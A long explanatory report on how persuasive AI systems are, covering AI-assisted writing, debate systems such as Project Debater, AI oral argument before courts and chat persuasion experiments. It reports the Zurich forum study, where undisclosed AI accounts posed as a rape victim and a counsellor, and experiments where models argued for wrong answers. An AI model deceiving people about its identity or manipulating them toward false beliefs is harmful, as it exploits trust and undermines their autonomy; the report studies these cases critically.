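Readers' impressions of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of 29 measures, partly because AI changed the weakest writing most. On a 100-point scale, it made writers who had sounded unconfident seem 18.3 points more confident, but those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6 points. The range of emotion also became narrower and more cheerful, with more hope and less anger. That may suit a wedding toast, but it hampers a speaker who wants an audience to share a grievance.

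AI assistance also made the writers' opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme. Most writers said they would dislike this, yet they edited the AI version only 23 percent of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases. Warning them about the distortion did not reliably change how often they edited or which version they preferred. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably reduce the exaggeration. Using software trained on readers' ratings to choose among several drafts cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers liked these drafts less, apparently because they sounded less clear and confident. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the distortions come from training, since developers adjust models towards answers that human raters like.

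A speaker can reduce the distortion by writing a full draft before using the model. The distortion averaged about 10 points when the model worked from bullet points and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph the person had written.

### Short messages against human writers

The best-known comparison with professionals is now dated, because its data are from late 2023. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and eight American political consultants almost the same task, which was to write a persuasive message of under 200 words. The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, deporting illegal immigrants and the claim that US elections are rigged. The researchers randomly assigned 4,955 Republicans and Democrats to read messages from one source or no messages, then measured their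 support for each position.

GPT-4's messages moved opinion 3.0 points further than the consultants' when arguing for a position and 2.4 points further when arguing against one. But the advantage came from the right-leaning side of each issue. GPT-4 outperformed the consultants by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged and by 6.3 points when opposing vaccine mandates. On the left-leaning side of all three issues, the differences were small and could easily have been due to chance.

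All eight consultants were Democrats, so their right-leaning messages may have been weaker because they were arguing for positions they did not hold. Those messages were as long as their others, so there is no obvious sign that they tried less hard. The left-leaning results are the fairer test of professional skill, and in those the consultants and the AI were about equally persuasive. The consultants also worked alone on an unfamiliar format, whereas campaign professionals often work in groups and can spend weeks on a text. There were only three consultant messages for each position, so one weak message could shift a result noticeably.

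The experiment also tested tailoring by having GPT-4 write some messages in the language of a partisan Democrat or Republican, without naming a party. Across the three issues, the version matching a reader's own party was not reliably more persuasive than the other one. Readers recognised the intended party only 46 percent of the time, so the imitation may have been poor. In a study by El Baff and colleagues, which Noels and colleagues summarise, raters found arguments that a model had rewritten for liberals or conservatives significantly more effective than the originals. However, the researchers had picked ineffective originals, which left plenty of room for improvement, and ratings are a weaker test than changes of opinion.

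Röttger and colleagues ran the closest successor study of 2026. In June of that year, 7,996 new readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph. AI-written paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further than human ones. The AI version had no detectable advantage when it had left readers with much the same impression as the person's own paragraph, but a 2.9-point advantage when it had changed that impression a lot. AI changed weak writing most, so much of that gain may have come from improving on poor paragraphs. The human writers were ordinary adults, and the AI text came from models available in mid-2025, so the result does not show how current models compare with professionals.

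### The ChangeMyView tests

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* describes a persuasion test based on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users award a "delta" to replies that change their view, even partly. Staff collected old posts with persuasive human replies and asked models to reply to the same posts. Human graders then scored both kinds of reply from 1 to 5, producing 3,000 evaluations. OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini in the 80th to 90th percentile, meaning that a random reply from one of these models had roughly an 80 to 90 percent chance of scoring higher than a random human reply. The graders had not written the original posts, and OpenAI posted nothing on the forum, so the test measured how persuasive the replies looked, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

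OpenAI soon dropped the test. Its *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, lists only persuasion games in which one model tries to influence another. It says the company was reconsidering its approach because real-world influence also depends on how people personalise, distribute and repeat a message.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers used accounts they controlled to answer 1,061 posts on the forum without disclosing that AI had written the replies. They excluded posts that later disappeared, which left 478.

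| Author of reply | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Human users | 3% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| AI given only the post | 17% |
| AI also given inferred personal details | 18% |

Another model guessed the details about the poster (age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics) from the person's posting history. These details added almost nothing. Training on successful human comments seems to have hurt, although that version also used only one model, while the other two versions used three.

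The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI authors. The human figure comes from ordinary forum replies, many of them casual. To allow for this, the researchers also compared the AI with experienced users who had earned at least 30 deltas, and the version that saw only the post still did better than 96 percent of them. This result is impressive, but the models date from 2024, and the people they persuaded had asked to hear opposing arguments.

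Linch compares the result with an OpenAI figure that puts GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile, and concludes that models may persuade better outside laboratory tests than in them. The gap between the figures is weak evidence for this because the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI compared single replies with human replies it had selected as persuasive, while the Zurich team compared average success rates with those of individual users, most of whom rarely earn a delta.

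Some of the replies also made false claims about who wrote them. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A supposed survivor's testimony carries authority that an honest writer without that experience cannot claim. *Can AI Change Your View?* gives no separate results for replies with false identities, so its results don't show how much of the success came from the arguments.

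The forum's moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against AI-written comments. Casey Fiesler, who studies information science at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the study had harmed the forum because users could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. 404 Media reported that the team decided not to publish after Reddit announced legal demands.

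The argument from importance is weak here because the researchers could have tested AI replies without inventing a rape victim. A trial without the false identities would also have been a better test of the models' ability to argue.

### How AI prose differs

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, compared what five models and Reddit users wrote about the same everyday questions. An AI system that labelled the persuasive techniques found appeals to logic in 68.9 percent of the models' turns and 22.6 percent of the human comments. People used more negative emotion and more testimony from non-experts, and only people made threats. The gap could be smaller in a speech, because nobody had asked the models to persuade and their answers tended to be long, which left more room for techniques of every kind.

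Other differences are less consistent. Poungpeth and colleagues cite earlier work in which models used more complex grammar and more moral language than people did, but Noels and colleagues report a study in which AI arguments about American politics were easier to read than human ones. Earlier research also found that people expressed support and trust more than models did, while in the 2026 audit the models offered more encouragement. A quarter of the audit's topics came from a mental health forum, where encouragement is natural. These traits seem to depend heavily on the subject and the instructions.

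Instructions affect how obvious the persuasion is. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) asked models to write persuasive texts and other models to spot the persuasion. Detection scores for the AI texts were about 10 percent higher than for human texts when the models wrote freely, and about 20 percent lower when the instructions called for subtlety. A heavy-handed draft may therefore be due more to vague instructions than to a limit of the model.

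Readers respond to the style even though they are bad at identifying it. In the experiment with political consultants, people attributed about 22 percent of GPT-4's messages to an AI, and those who had read only human messages made the same guess 25 percent of the time. Röttger and colleagues found that readers judged AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. In a game with real money, readers also entrusted the writers of AI text with 1.6 pence more out of 20. These results don't show which trait, such as logic or moral language, is responsible. Labeling the text as AI-written can also weaken its effect.

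### Whole speeches

Unlike a 200-word message, a speech may have to hold attention for twenty minutes, return to an earlier image and build towards an ending. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of longer texts. In it, GPT-4.1 wrote 152 opening speeches for debates, each about 600 words long, or four to five minutes aloud. Five AI judges all scored them above 152 speeches by expert human debaters.

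No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches. The judges had ranked older speeches much as human raters did and gave very low marks to text from earlier systems, so they do not simply favour machine-written text. But telling a good speech from a clumsy GPT-2 one is easier than choosing between two good ones. The human speeches were also transcripts of recordings and, as Aristotle's remark about orators suggests, comparing speeches on paper favours those written to be read.

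*ParliaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI-generated speeches in the style of the British parliament, also relies on AI judges. Its instructions for judging authenticity list perfect grammar among the signs of AI writing, a rule that would count against a careful human speechwriter. A convincing test would have professional speechwriters and a current model work from the same brief, have the same person deliver both speeches, and measure the opinions of listeners who do not know who wrote which speech.

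The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many MPs use tools like ChatGPT every day to draft letters and parliamentary speeches. His team plays "ChatGPT Bingo" with stock phrases such as "I rise to speak". The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat pointed to the same phrase in the Commons when he accused Labour members of reading out text written by ChatGPT. PoliticsHome counted 601 uses of "I rise to speak" in both Houses in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 227 in the same period of 2023. The increase may reflect AI use, but many MPs were new after the 2024 election, and people also copy each other's phrases.

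Researchers have better figures for written motions. A team from Edinburgh Napier University and Chalmers University of Technology ran detection software on about 4,200 motions submitted at Westminster since 2022. The share with AI-assisted text rose from 3.5 percent to 15 percent in 2026, Holyrood reported. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so some early cases may be false alarms. In Sweden, the share of motions with at least one AI-assisted paragraph rose from 1.7 percent in 2022–2023 to 9.4 percent in 2025–2026, according to Chalmers's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. None of the British MPs had disclosed using AI, according to Edinburgh Napier's *Calls for greater transparency*. A similar count for speeches would therefore also have to rely on detection software or on what politicians admit.

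## Debating opponents and answering judges

A speechwriter can spend a week on a draft, but a debater has to answer a speech that ended seconds ago, and a lawyer in an appeal court has to answer judges who interrupt. In the 2010s, IBM built a machine for live debate, which lost its best-known contest to a human champion. A general-purpose language model released in 2024 has since competed about evenly with experienced debaters. Nobody seems to have tested a current model against leading debaters in front of a live audience.

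Suppose a council is debating whether to make the city's buses free. A speaker against the plan says that it would cost £9 million a year, that the buses would become overcrowded, and that people would drive whatever the fare because the buses are infrequent. The next speaker has to remember these points and decide which to answer. The point about infrequent buses most needs an answer, because free travel achieves little if drivers stay in their cars. It also conflicts with the complaint about overcrowding, since buses that attract no new passengers won't fill up. A debater who notices this can weaken both points in one sentence. If a councillor then asks whether free fares would be worth losing the night buses, the speaker needs to say yes or no before explaining why.

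### How Project Debater worked

IBM started work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming for a live debate with a human champion. The format was a simplified parliamentary debate. Both sides learned the motion 15 minutes beforehand, then took turns giving two speeches of up to four minutes each and a two-minute closing statement. The system gave its speeches without human help, using a chain of separate programs that Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) describe in *An autonomous debating system*.

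Long before any debate, software split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed them by their words and by the people, organisations and Wikipedia topics they mentioned. Once the system had a motion, it searched this index for claims and evidence. Neural networks ranked the sentences by how likely they were to contain a relevant argument, and other programs worked out which side each supported. The search also covered related topics, so a motion about America's two-party system could bring in arguments about multi-party systems. IBM's researchers called this step argument mining.

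A second store held material that people had written or edited for use in many debates. For example, if the motion proposed to ban something, the system could argue that bans create black markets. The store also contained counter-arguments, quotations, analogies and ways to frame a subject.

To prepare its rebuttals, the system listed claims the opponent might make, taking them from the newspaper search, the general store and, for a few motions, a debating website called iDebate. After the opponent spoke, speech recognition transcribed the speech, and other programs checked which predicted claims had come up. The system then used the replies it had matched to those claims. Certain words, such as "harmful", could also trigger a reply that a person had written in advance.

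The last program assembled the speech by removing repetitions, grouping similar arguments, choosing a theme to introduce each group and fitting the material into a template. A synthetic voice then read the speech out. Over 78 test motions, newspaper material made up about 42 percent of the words, the general store 27 percent and standard connecting text 18 percent. Rebuttals and the claims they answered made up the remaining 14 percent, approximately.

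This design could answer a point it had predicted, so it might have had a good reply on cost in the debate about buses. But it matched the opponent's claims one at a time, and the published design had no step for comparing them with each other, so it would probably have missed the contradiction between claiming that buses are empty and claiming that they are overcrowded.

### The debate with Harish Natarajan

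On 11 February 2019, Project Debater argued in San Francisco that governments should subsidise preschool. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, the 2012 European champion and a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships. About 700 people attended, according to Government Technology.

Hot Air's *Humans defeat AI in debate. For now* (2021) recounts that the machine presented a lot of research, while Natarajan relied mainly on principle and pointed to what else the money could pay for. His approach made much of the machine's evidence less useful. He could accept a study showing that preschool helps children and still oppose the motion, because the study does not show that preschool is the best use of the money. Some of the machine's lines would have suited almost any opponent. MPR News' *An Intelligence Squared debate* (2019) quotes one: "I sometimes listen to opponents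 and wonder: what do they want?"

Before the debate, 79 percent of the audience supported the subsidy and 13 percent opposed it. Fortune (2019) reported that the audience gave Natarajan the victory, but VentureBeat (2019) called the debate an apparent draw, saying that 17 percent of the people on each side had changed their minds. The figure probably refers to a single swing of 17 points from support to opposition, which would have left 62 percent in favor and 30 percent opposed. Even if 17 percent of each side did switch, Natarajan won, because six times as many people had started on the machine's side and he therefore gained more supporters than he lost.

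The starting positions favoured Natarajan, because he could win over up to 87 percent of the audience and the machine only 21 percent, but that does not explain why the machine lost so many supporters. Perhaps many of them had never heard a good case against preschool subsidies. If so, a human defending the motion might have lost votes too, but one debate is not enough to tell.

The audience apparently learned more from the machine. VentureBeat reported that more than half said it had enriched their knowledge, compared with about 20 percent for Natarajan. Government Technology gives Natarajan the lead on this question, but this is probably a mistake, because the same sentence calls the better speaker "it" and says it argued for the subsidy. Noam Slonim, who led the project, conceded on stage that the machine's "rhetorical skills still were not at the level of Harish".

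### The 2021 evaluation

Slonim and colleagues also tested the system on 78 motions. For most of these they had eight opening speeches. Two were by expert human debaters, one was by Project Debater, and the rest either came from rival software or strung together arguments that people or programs had supplied. Crowd workers read the speeches without knowing their sources and rated how good each was as an opening. Project Debater scored well above every alternative except the human experts, who scored slightly but reliably higher.

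The test of rebuttal was less demanding. Crowd workers read an opening speech by the machine, a human expert's speech against the motion and the machine's second speech. On 50 of the 78 motions, their average agreement that the machine was performing decently was at least 4 out of 5. But the expert had recorded the opposing speech in reply to another person, so was not answering the machine's own arguments. The researchers also did not collect ratings of a human debater in the machine's place. The scores show that the machine could take part in a debate, but not how close it came to an expert over a whole debate.

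The system sometimes strayed from the motion. It brought up livestock in a debate about increasing the use of artificial insemination, and in one about ending subsidies for athletes, it talked at length about sports injuries and only partly addressed the subsidies. Its speeches averaged 793 words in total on the motions it handled worst, compared with 1,496 on the best ones, because strict filters removed so much material.

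Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that one neural network could handle a whole debate, and argued that debate lay outside AI's "comfort zone" because it lacks the clear winners and well-defined moves of a game like chess. The first judgement soon became outdated. A modern language model can read the motion and the exchange so far, then write the next speech on its own. It can answer claims without having predicted them.

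### A language model against 20 debaters

The clearest test of such a model is *This House Debates AI*, by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026). They set Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Five raters then read an anonymised version of each debate, chose a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

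The model won 51.2 percent of the time, which is probably 256 of 500 verdicts, with five verdicts on each of 100 debates. Chance could shift that result by four or five points in either direction, and by more if raters of the same debate tended to agree, so the model and the humans were effectively level.

The model ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. It took part in all 100 debates, while the humans averaged five each, so an easy motion or a generous set of raters could change a human's average much more. Some of the five people who ranked above the model may have been no better than it was, and some of those below may have been unlucky.

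Raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about equal on most measures of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. The originality result is more surprising than the others, because AI-written speeches tend to be uniform. But each rater saw only one or a few of the model's speeches, so repetition across 100 debates would be hard to notice.

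Raters' opinions also tended to move towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether the model or a human had argued for it. The winners may have persuaded them, or raters who were already warming to one side may have judged its debater more kindly.

*Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) analyses 30 debates between humans and Agent4Debate, a system in which several language-model agents work together. Software transcribed the humans' speeches, and the paper notes that verbal tics and transcription errors may have lowered their scores for language.

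Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also found that newer systems beat world championship debaters at persuading one person in conversation. A current model would probably beat most of the 20 debaters in writing. This is still a prediction, because private conversations don't test how well a model answers an opponent who is trying to rebut its case.

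### Formal winners and persuasive speakers

Raters may reward a debater who sounds right even when the argument is weak. In August 2026, researchers from the University of Liverpool, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Leeds tried to separate sounding right from arguing well using PERSUASIO, a debating platform they describe in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. The platform enforces rules from formal argumentation theory, which studies how arguments attack and support each other.

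An argument counts as defended when its supporter has an answer to every attack on it. In the debate about buses, Ana claims that buses should be free because fares stop poor residents from getting to work. Ben objects that the poorest residents already qualify for free passes, which leaves Ana's claim unsupported for the moment. She replies that four out of five people who qualify have never managed to get a pass. This answers Ben's objection, so her original reason supports her claim again. If Ben can show that her figure is wrong, she needs a new defence against his objection.

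PERSUASIO sorts each sentence into one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking for the other side's view, conceding a point or withdrawing one. It also records each debater's commitments, the statements they have made or accepted. A debater loses by withdrawing their own opening claim or conceding their opponent's. Otherwise, the debate ends in a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person is taking part.

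Ana could avoid defeat by refusing to give up her claim, even if Ben refuted every reason she gave, because the software does not calculate whose arguments survived. When a language model debates, it also decides whether its own words amounted to a concession. The researchers chose this rule because human debaters recognise for themselves when an opponent has undermined their position, but the researchers acknowledge that some models may be too ready to concede and others too reluctant.

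The experiment had 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The human debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions: alone, as a team of agents, and as a team that could also look up earlier political arguments. Crowd workers compared four-turn excerpts 9,702 times, choosing the more persuasive speaker each time. All nine AI versions ranked above all 13 students.

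The ranking by formal wins was very different:

| Debater | Rank by readers' choices | Rank by formal wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with look-up | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with look-up | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

Students took five of the top ten places in the formal ranking. The researchers conclude that the models' fluency and confidence impress readers more than their logic justifies. They also found that working in teams and looking up information made the models more persuasive to readers but did not reliably help them win.

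The contrast is real, but it is weak evidence that the models reasoned badly. Developers train models to be agreeable, and an agreeable debater is likely to concede too soon. Readers also saw only four turns, while the formal result could depend on a much later concession. The students appeared in 48 of the 192 debates, and Mistral Medium never faced a human, so its second place may be a poor guide to how it would do against one. The researchers published no margins of error and describe the work as exploratory. The comparison would have been more informative if a neutral judge had decided whether each argument survived.

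Even a perfect formal judge would not measure rhetoric, because Aristotle's speaker aims to influence the audience's judgement. In most public debates nobody expects the opponent to give in, and a politician who wins over the hall has succeeded even if the rival concedes nothing. Conceding a point sometimes helps, as when the paramedic admits to having supported budget cuts before defending the ambulance station. PERSUASIO allows small concessions without declaring a loser, but its instructions to the models rank conceding and withdrawing as the least persuasive moves.

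Logic matters to a speaker because somebody may expose a bad argument. A judge can stop the speaker to ask about a flawed reason that a festival crowd might never notice. Formal tests are therefore more relevant to courtrooms than to rallies, provided they measure the strength of the argument and not the debater's stubbornness.

### Claude at the Supreme Court

In an American appeal, lawyers first submit written arguments, called briefs, and then answer the judges' questions aloud. In July 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky published *Automating oral argument*, which describes how he had Claude argue a case that he himself had argued before the US Supreme Court in October 2024. The case, *Williams v. Reed*, concerned whether a state can make people go through its administrative process before suing over their federal rights.

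Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the main precedents and some advice on addressing the court, then asked it to answer the questions the justices had asked him. He used a synthetic version of his own voice to read the answers aloud and spliced them into the court's recording between the justices' real questions. The result sounds like a hearing, but he left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers, tidied the transcript and cleaned up the audio.

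Unikowsky concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate and might soon surpass the best. He found Claude's answers clear and responsive, and some included arguments he had not thought of. "I think many of its answers were as good or better than mine," he told Law360. Claude missed the point of a few questions, but he noted that this happens to human lawyers too.

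The test's main weakness, reflected in the questions Unikowsky left out, is that Claude never had to defend its answers under pressure. The justices had been responding to him, so they never followed up on anything Claude said. In a real hearing, a judge who doubts an answer can ask about it again, narrow it or test it against a hypothetical case. Unikowsky also judged the performance himself, knowing which answers were Claude's. And because the real argument had been public for months, Claude may have learned something about it in training.

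Unikowsky's broader argument is based on speed. He asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side. Claude hesitated because the amendment has nothing to do with the case, but when he insisted, it produced three arguments he doubted he could have improved on in six hours. He reasoned that a system so much better than people at hard questions should be better at easy ones too, just as a computer that can multiply 100-digit numbers can multiply two-digit ones.

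Answering a judge is not quite like doing arithmetic, because a judge's question may have a purpose that isn't stated. The judge may be worried about a different case or may be offering the lawyer a way out of a difficulty. Claude misunderstood questions by missing purposes like these. Its first reaction to the Prohibition question was sound, though, because an advocate who invents a connection to please a judge may lose the court's trust.

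A later experiment found a more serious version of this weakness. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, repeated Unikowsky's exercise with newer models and the appeal in *TikTok v. Garland*. When a judge asked the government to distinguish a precedent on Americans' right to receive foreign speech, a model's first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer made only after further questions. But when the researchers included a false account of another precedent in a question, the model accepted it and based its answer on it. A good advocate would have politely corrected the judge, because judges do sometimes misremember cases and accepting a false premise can give away an argument the client needs.

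Directly after describing Unikowsky's oral argument test, Ho and Martin also quote Justice Elena Kagan's remark that Claude had done an "exceptional job". Above the Law explains that Kagan was praising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's analysis of a different case, *Smith v. Arizona*, in an earlier experiment by Unikowsky. She was endorsing Claude's legal analysis, but not its performance as an advocate.

None of these experiments measured whether Claude's answers would have changed a judge's vote. Lawyers generally think briefs matter more than oral argument, and Unikowsky used this to argue that courts could try AI advocates at little risk. If they are right, it is also hard to show that a better oral advocate, human or AI, wins more cases. Unikowsky also hoped that AI would stop a lawyer's charm from influencing the law. Above the Law objected that voices also trigger stereotypes, and that AI would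 let clients exploit those stereotypes by choosing from unlimited speakers.

### AI in the judges' seats

Lawyers already use AI to rehearse. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can play the justices. They took 62 Supreme Court cases argued in 2024, gave the models the facts and the argument so far, and asked what a particular justice would say next.

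When people compared pairs of responses for realism, they preferred the best simulator 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half, while the justices' real words scored 41 percent. This doesn't mean that the models ask better questions than the court, because real justices also make procedural remarks, which look dull beside a pointed question, and none of the raters had ever argued before an appeal court.

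The models did much worse when the researchers altered what the advocate had just said. In some tests the advocate was rude to the court, and in others they suddenly conceded the case and began arguing for the other side. Even the best models objected to fewer than 40 percent of the rude remarks and fewer than 10 percent of the switches. Yet their questions were, on average, more combative in tone than the justices'.

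The simulators were better at finding flaws in an argument. The strongest models caught more than 80 percent of the planted errors in seven of ten categories, though all of them struggled with misleading numbers and unrepresentative samples. The simulators also asked a narrow range of questions. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues report in *Facts & Fictions*, a summary of the research, that they almost never posed hypothetical cases, which justices often use to find the limits of an advocate's principle. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better.

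Neal Katyal, who argued successfully against President Trump's tariffs at the Supreme Court, has made larger claims for AI rehearsal. Bloomberg Government's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* reports that in a TED Talk he credited a system built by the company Harvey with predicting some of the justices' questions "almost verbatim". The legal scholar Josh Blackman replied that many of the predictions matched the real questions only in topic. The number of predictions also matters, because a long enough list will contain some close matches by luck. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each simulator produced 27 sets of questions for every opening statement it received. Most simulators touched on more than 60 percent of the issues the justices had raised, but the best covered only 41 percent in full.

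When Ho and Martin had a model draft questions for judges to ask, they found that it gave each issue about as much attention as the briefs did, whereas judges often use a hearing to ask about what the lawyers left out. The model's questions also stood alone, while judges build on one another's questions. A lawyer who rehearsed only with such a system would be well prepared for questions about the arguments in the briefs, but less prepared for questions about what the briefs omitted.

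## Persuading one person in conversation

AI systems have their best results in private conversation, where the persuader has no opponent to rebut or judges to satisfy, and the listener can explain what it would take for them to agree. In experiments during 2025 and 2026, leading models moved British adults' political opinions further in typed chats than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, and they raised more money for charity. Much of their lead seems to come from how much they can write in a few minutes. When researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they were only as persuasive as the best-prepared humans.

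In a chat, a persuader can respond to a listener's particular objection, which a speaker in a hall could only have guessed at. For example, if the subject is raising the state pension age, a listener might type that her brother is a roofer whose knees are already worn out. The persuader can then suggest an earlier pension for people in heavy trades. A human typing against the clock may only have time to make that suggestion. An AI model can also explain how it might work, estimate what it would cost and ask about the brother, all before the human has finished typing a sentence.

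### Earlier tests

GPT-4 was the first model to do well in a large test of this kind. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute typed debates with either another participant or the model. Each person defended an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after. Some opponents, human or AI, received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

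With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than an ordinary human opponent in 64.4 percent of the cases where the two differed. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher with GPT-4 than with the human. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 21.9 percent higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the same facts.

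The paper originally reported that the personal facts made GPT-4 reliably more persuasive than GPT-4 without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, so if the facts made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 percent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than people, but it doesn't establish that the facts were the reason.

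GPT-4's instructions also limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than the humans did. The participants were hard to persuade because they had to argue for a position themselves. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts, they tended to end up more attached to the side they had defended.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting. On each of ten two-choice questions, the persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to promote either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5 percent of the time with Claude and 59.9 percent of the time with a human. Claude's lead was about 3 points when persuaders promoted right answers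 and 10 points when they promoted wrong ones.

In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did not reliably beat the human persuaders from the original experiment overall, but it was better than they were at promoting wrong answers. Both models lost influence as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost roughly a point with each question, mainly because of questions on which it promoted the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards, 60.5 percent of the time instead of 72.6 percent. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

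### Against experts

These tests compared AI with members of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with people who had much more skill and preparation, in British chat experiments published in June 2026 and revised in November. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI argued for one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or returning the Parthenon Marbles, and were instructed to rely on information. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

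| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament players | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The last two columns are in points on the 100-point scale. In every group except the ordinary crowd workers, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament players and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. The debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50, well short of the £15 they would have earned by matching the AI. With this much money at stake, lack of effort is unlikely to explain the result.

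The study also gives AI's lead over the elite debaters as 6.0 points. Both leads use the debaters' effect of 8.3 points but different averages for AI. The smaller lead uses AI's average across the first three experiments, about 12.9 points. The larger uses AI's effect in only the experiment with these debaters, about 14.3 points, and is the more direct comparison because the listeners came from the same pool at the same time. The overall average is lower because AI apparently did less well in the third experiment, which included the canvassers. AI's lead over the canvassers within that experiment is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 5.9 points.

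An average can hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. They adjusted each person's score towards the average for their group, because a few lucky conversations can make anyone look exceptional. The best persuader, a debater who had received coaching, scored 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly above AI's (43 debaters had two scores each, from before and after coaching). If the humans had been as good as AI, about 16 would have been expected by chance.

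AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the policy at the start and 3.7 points among those who were fairly supportive, perhaps because supporters had less room to increase their support. Its lead was also larger among listeners who knew less about the issue.

### Coaching the debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the elite debaters a chance to learn from the AI, as chess and Go players have learned from programs that beat them. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and review their own conversations, which showed how far each listener's opinion had moved. At any point in a transcript, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place. They then tried to persuade people on the same issues again, for the same prizes.

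The debaters wrote about 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims. But their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger. This suggests that not knowing the AI's methods was not their main problem. They may have known what a stronger reply looked like but lacked the time to type it.

### Length and speed

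In the first experiment, an elite debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. AI averaged 294 words and started to reply in less than a second. Over six replies, that comes to nearly 1,800 words from AI and about 320 from the debater. AI's throughput, the rate at which it produced words, was many times higher.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers slowed some of the AI systems down. They delayed each message by a random time averaging about 92 seconds and aimed for the debaters' average length. Models are bad at obeying word limits, so the researchers recalculated the limit every day:

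> new target = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

"Share collected" is the fraction of the planned conversations already finished. If debaters average 50 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations, its new target is (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 40 words. If it averages 40 words over the second half, its overall average will be 50.

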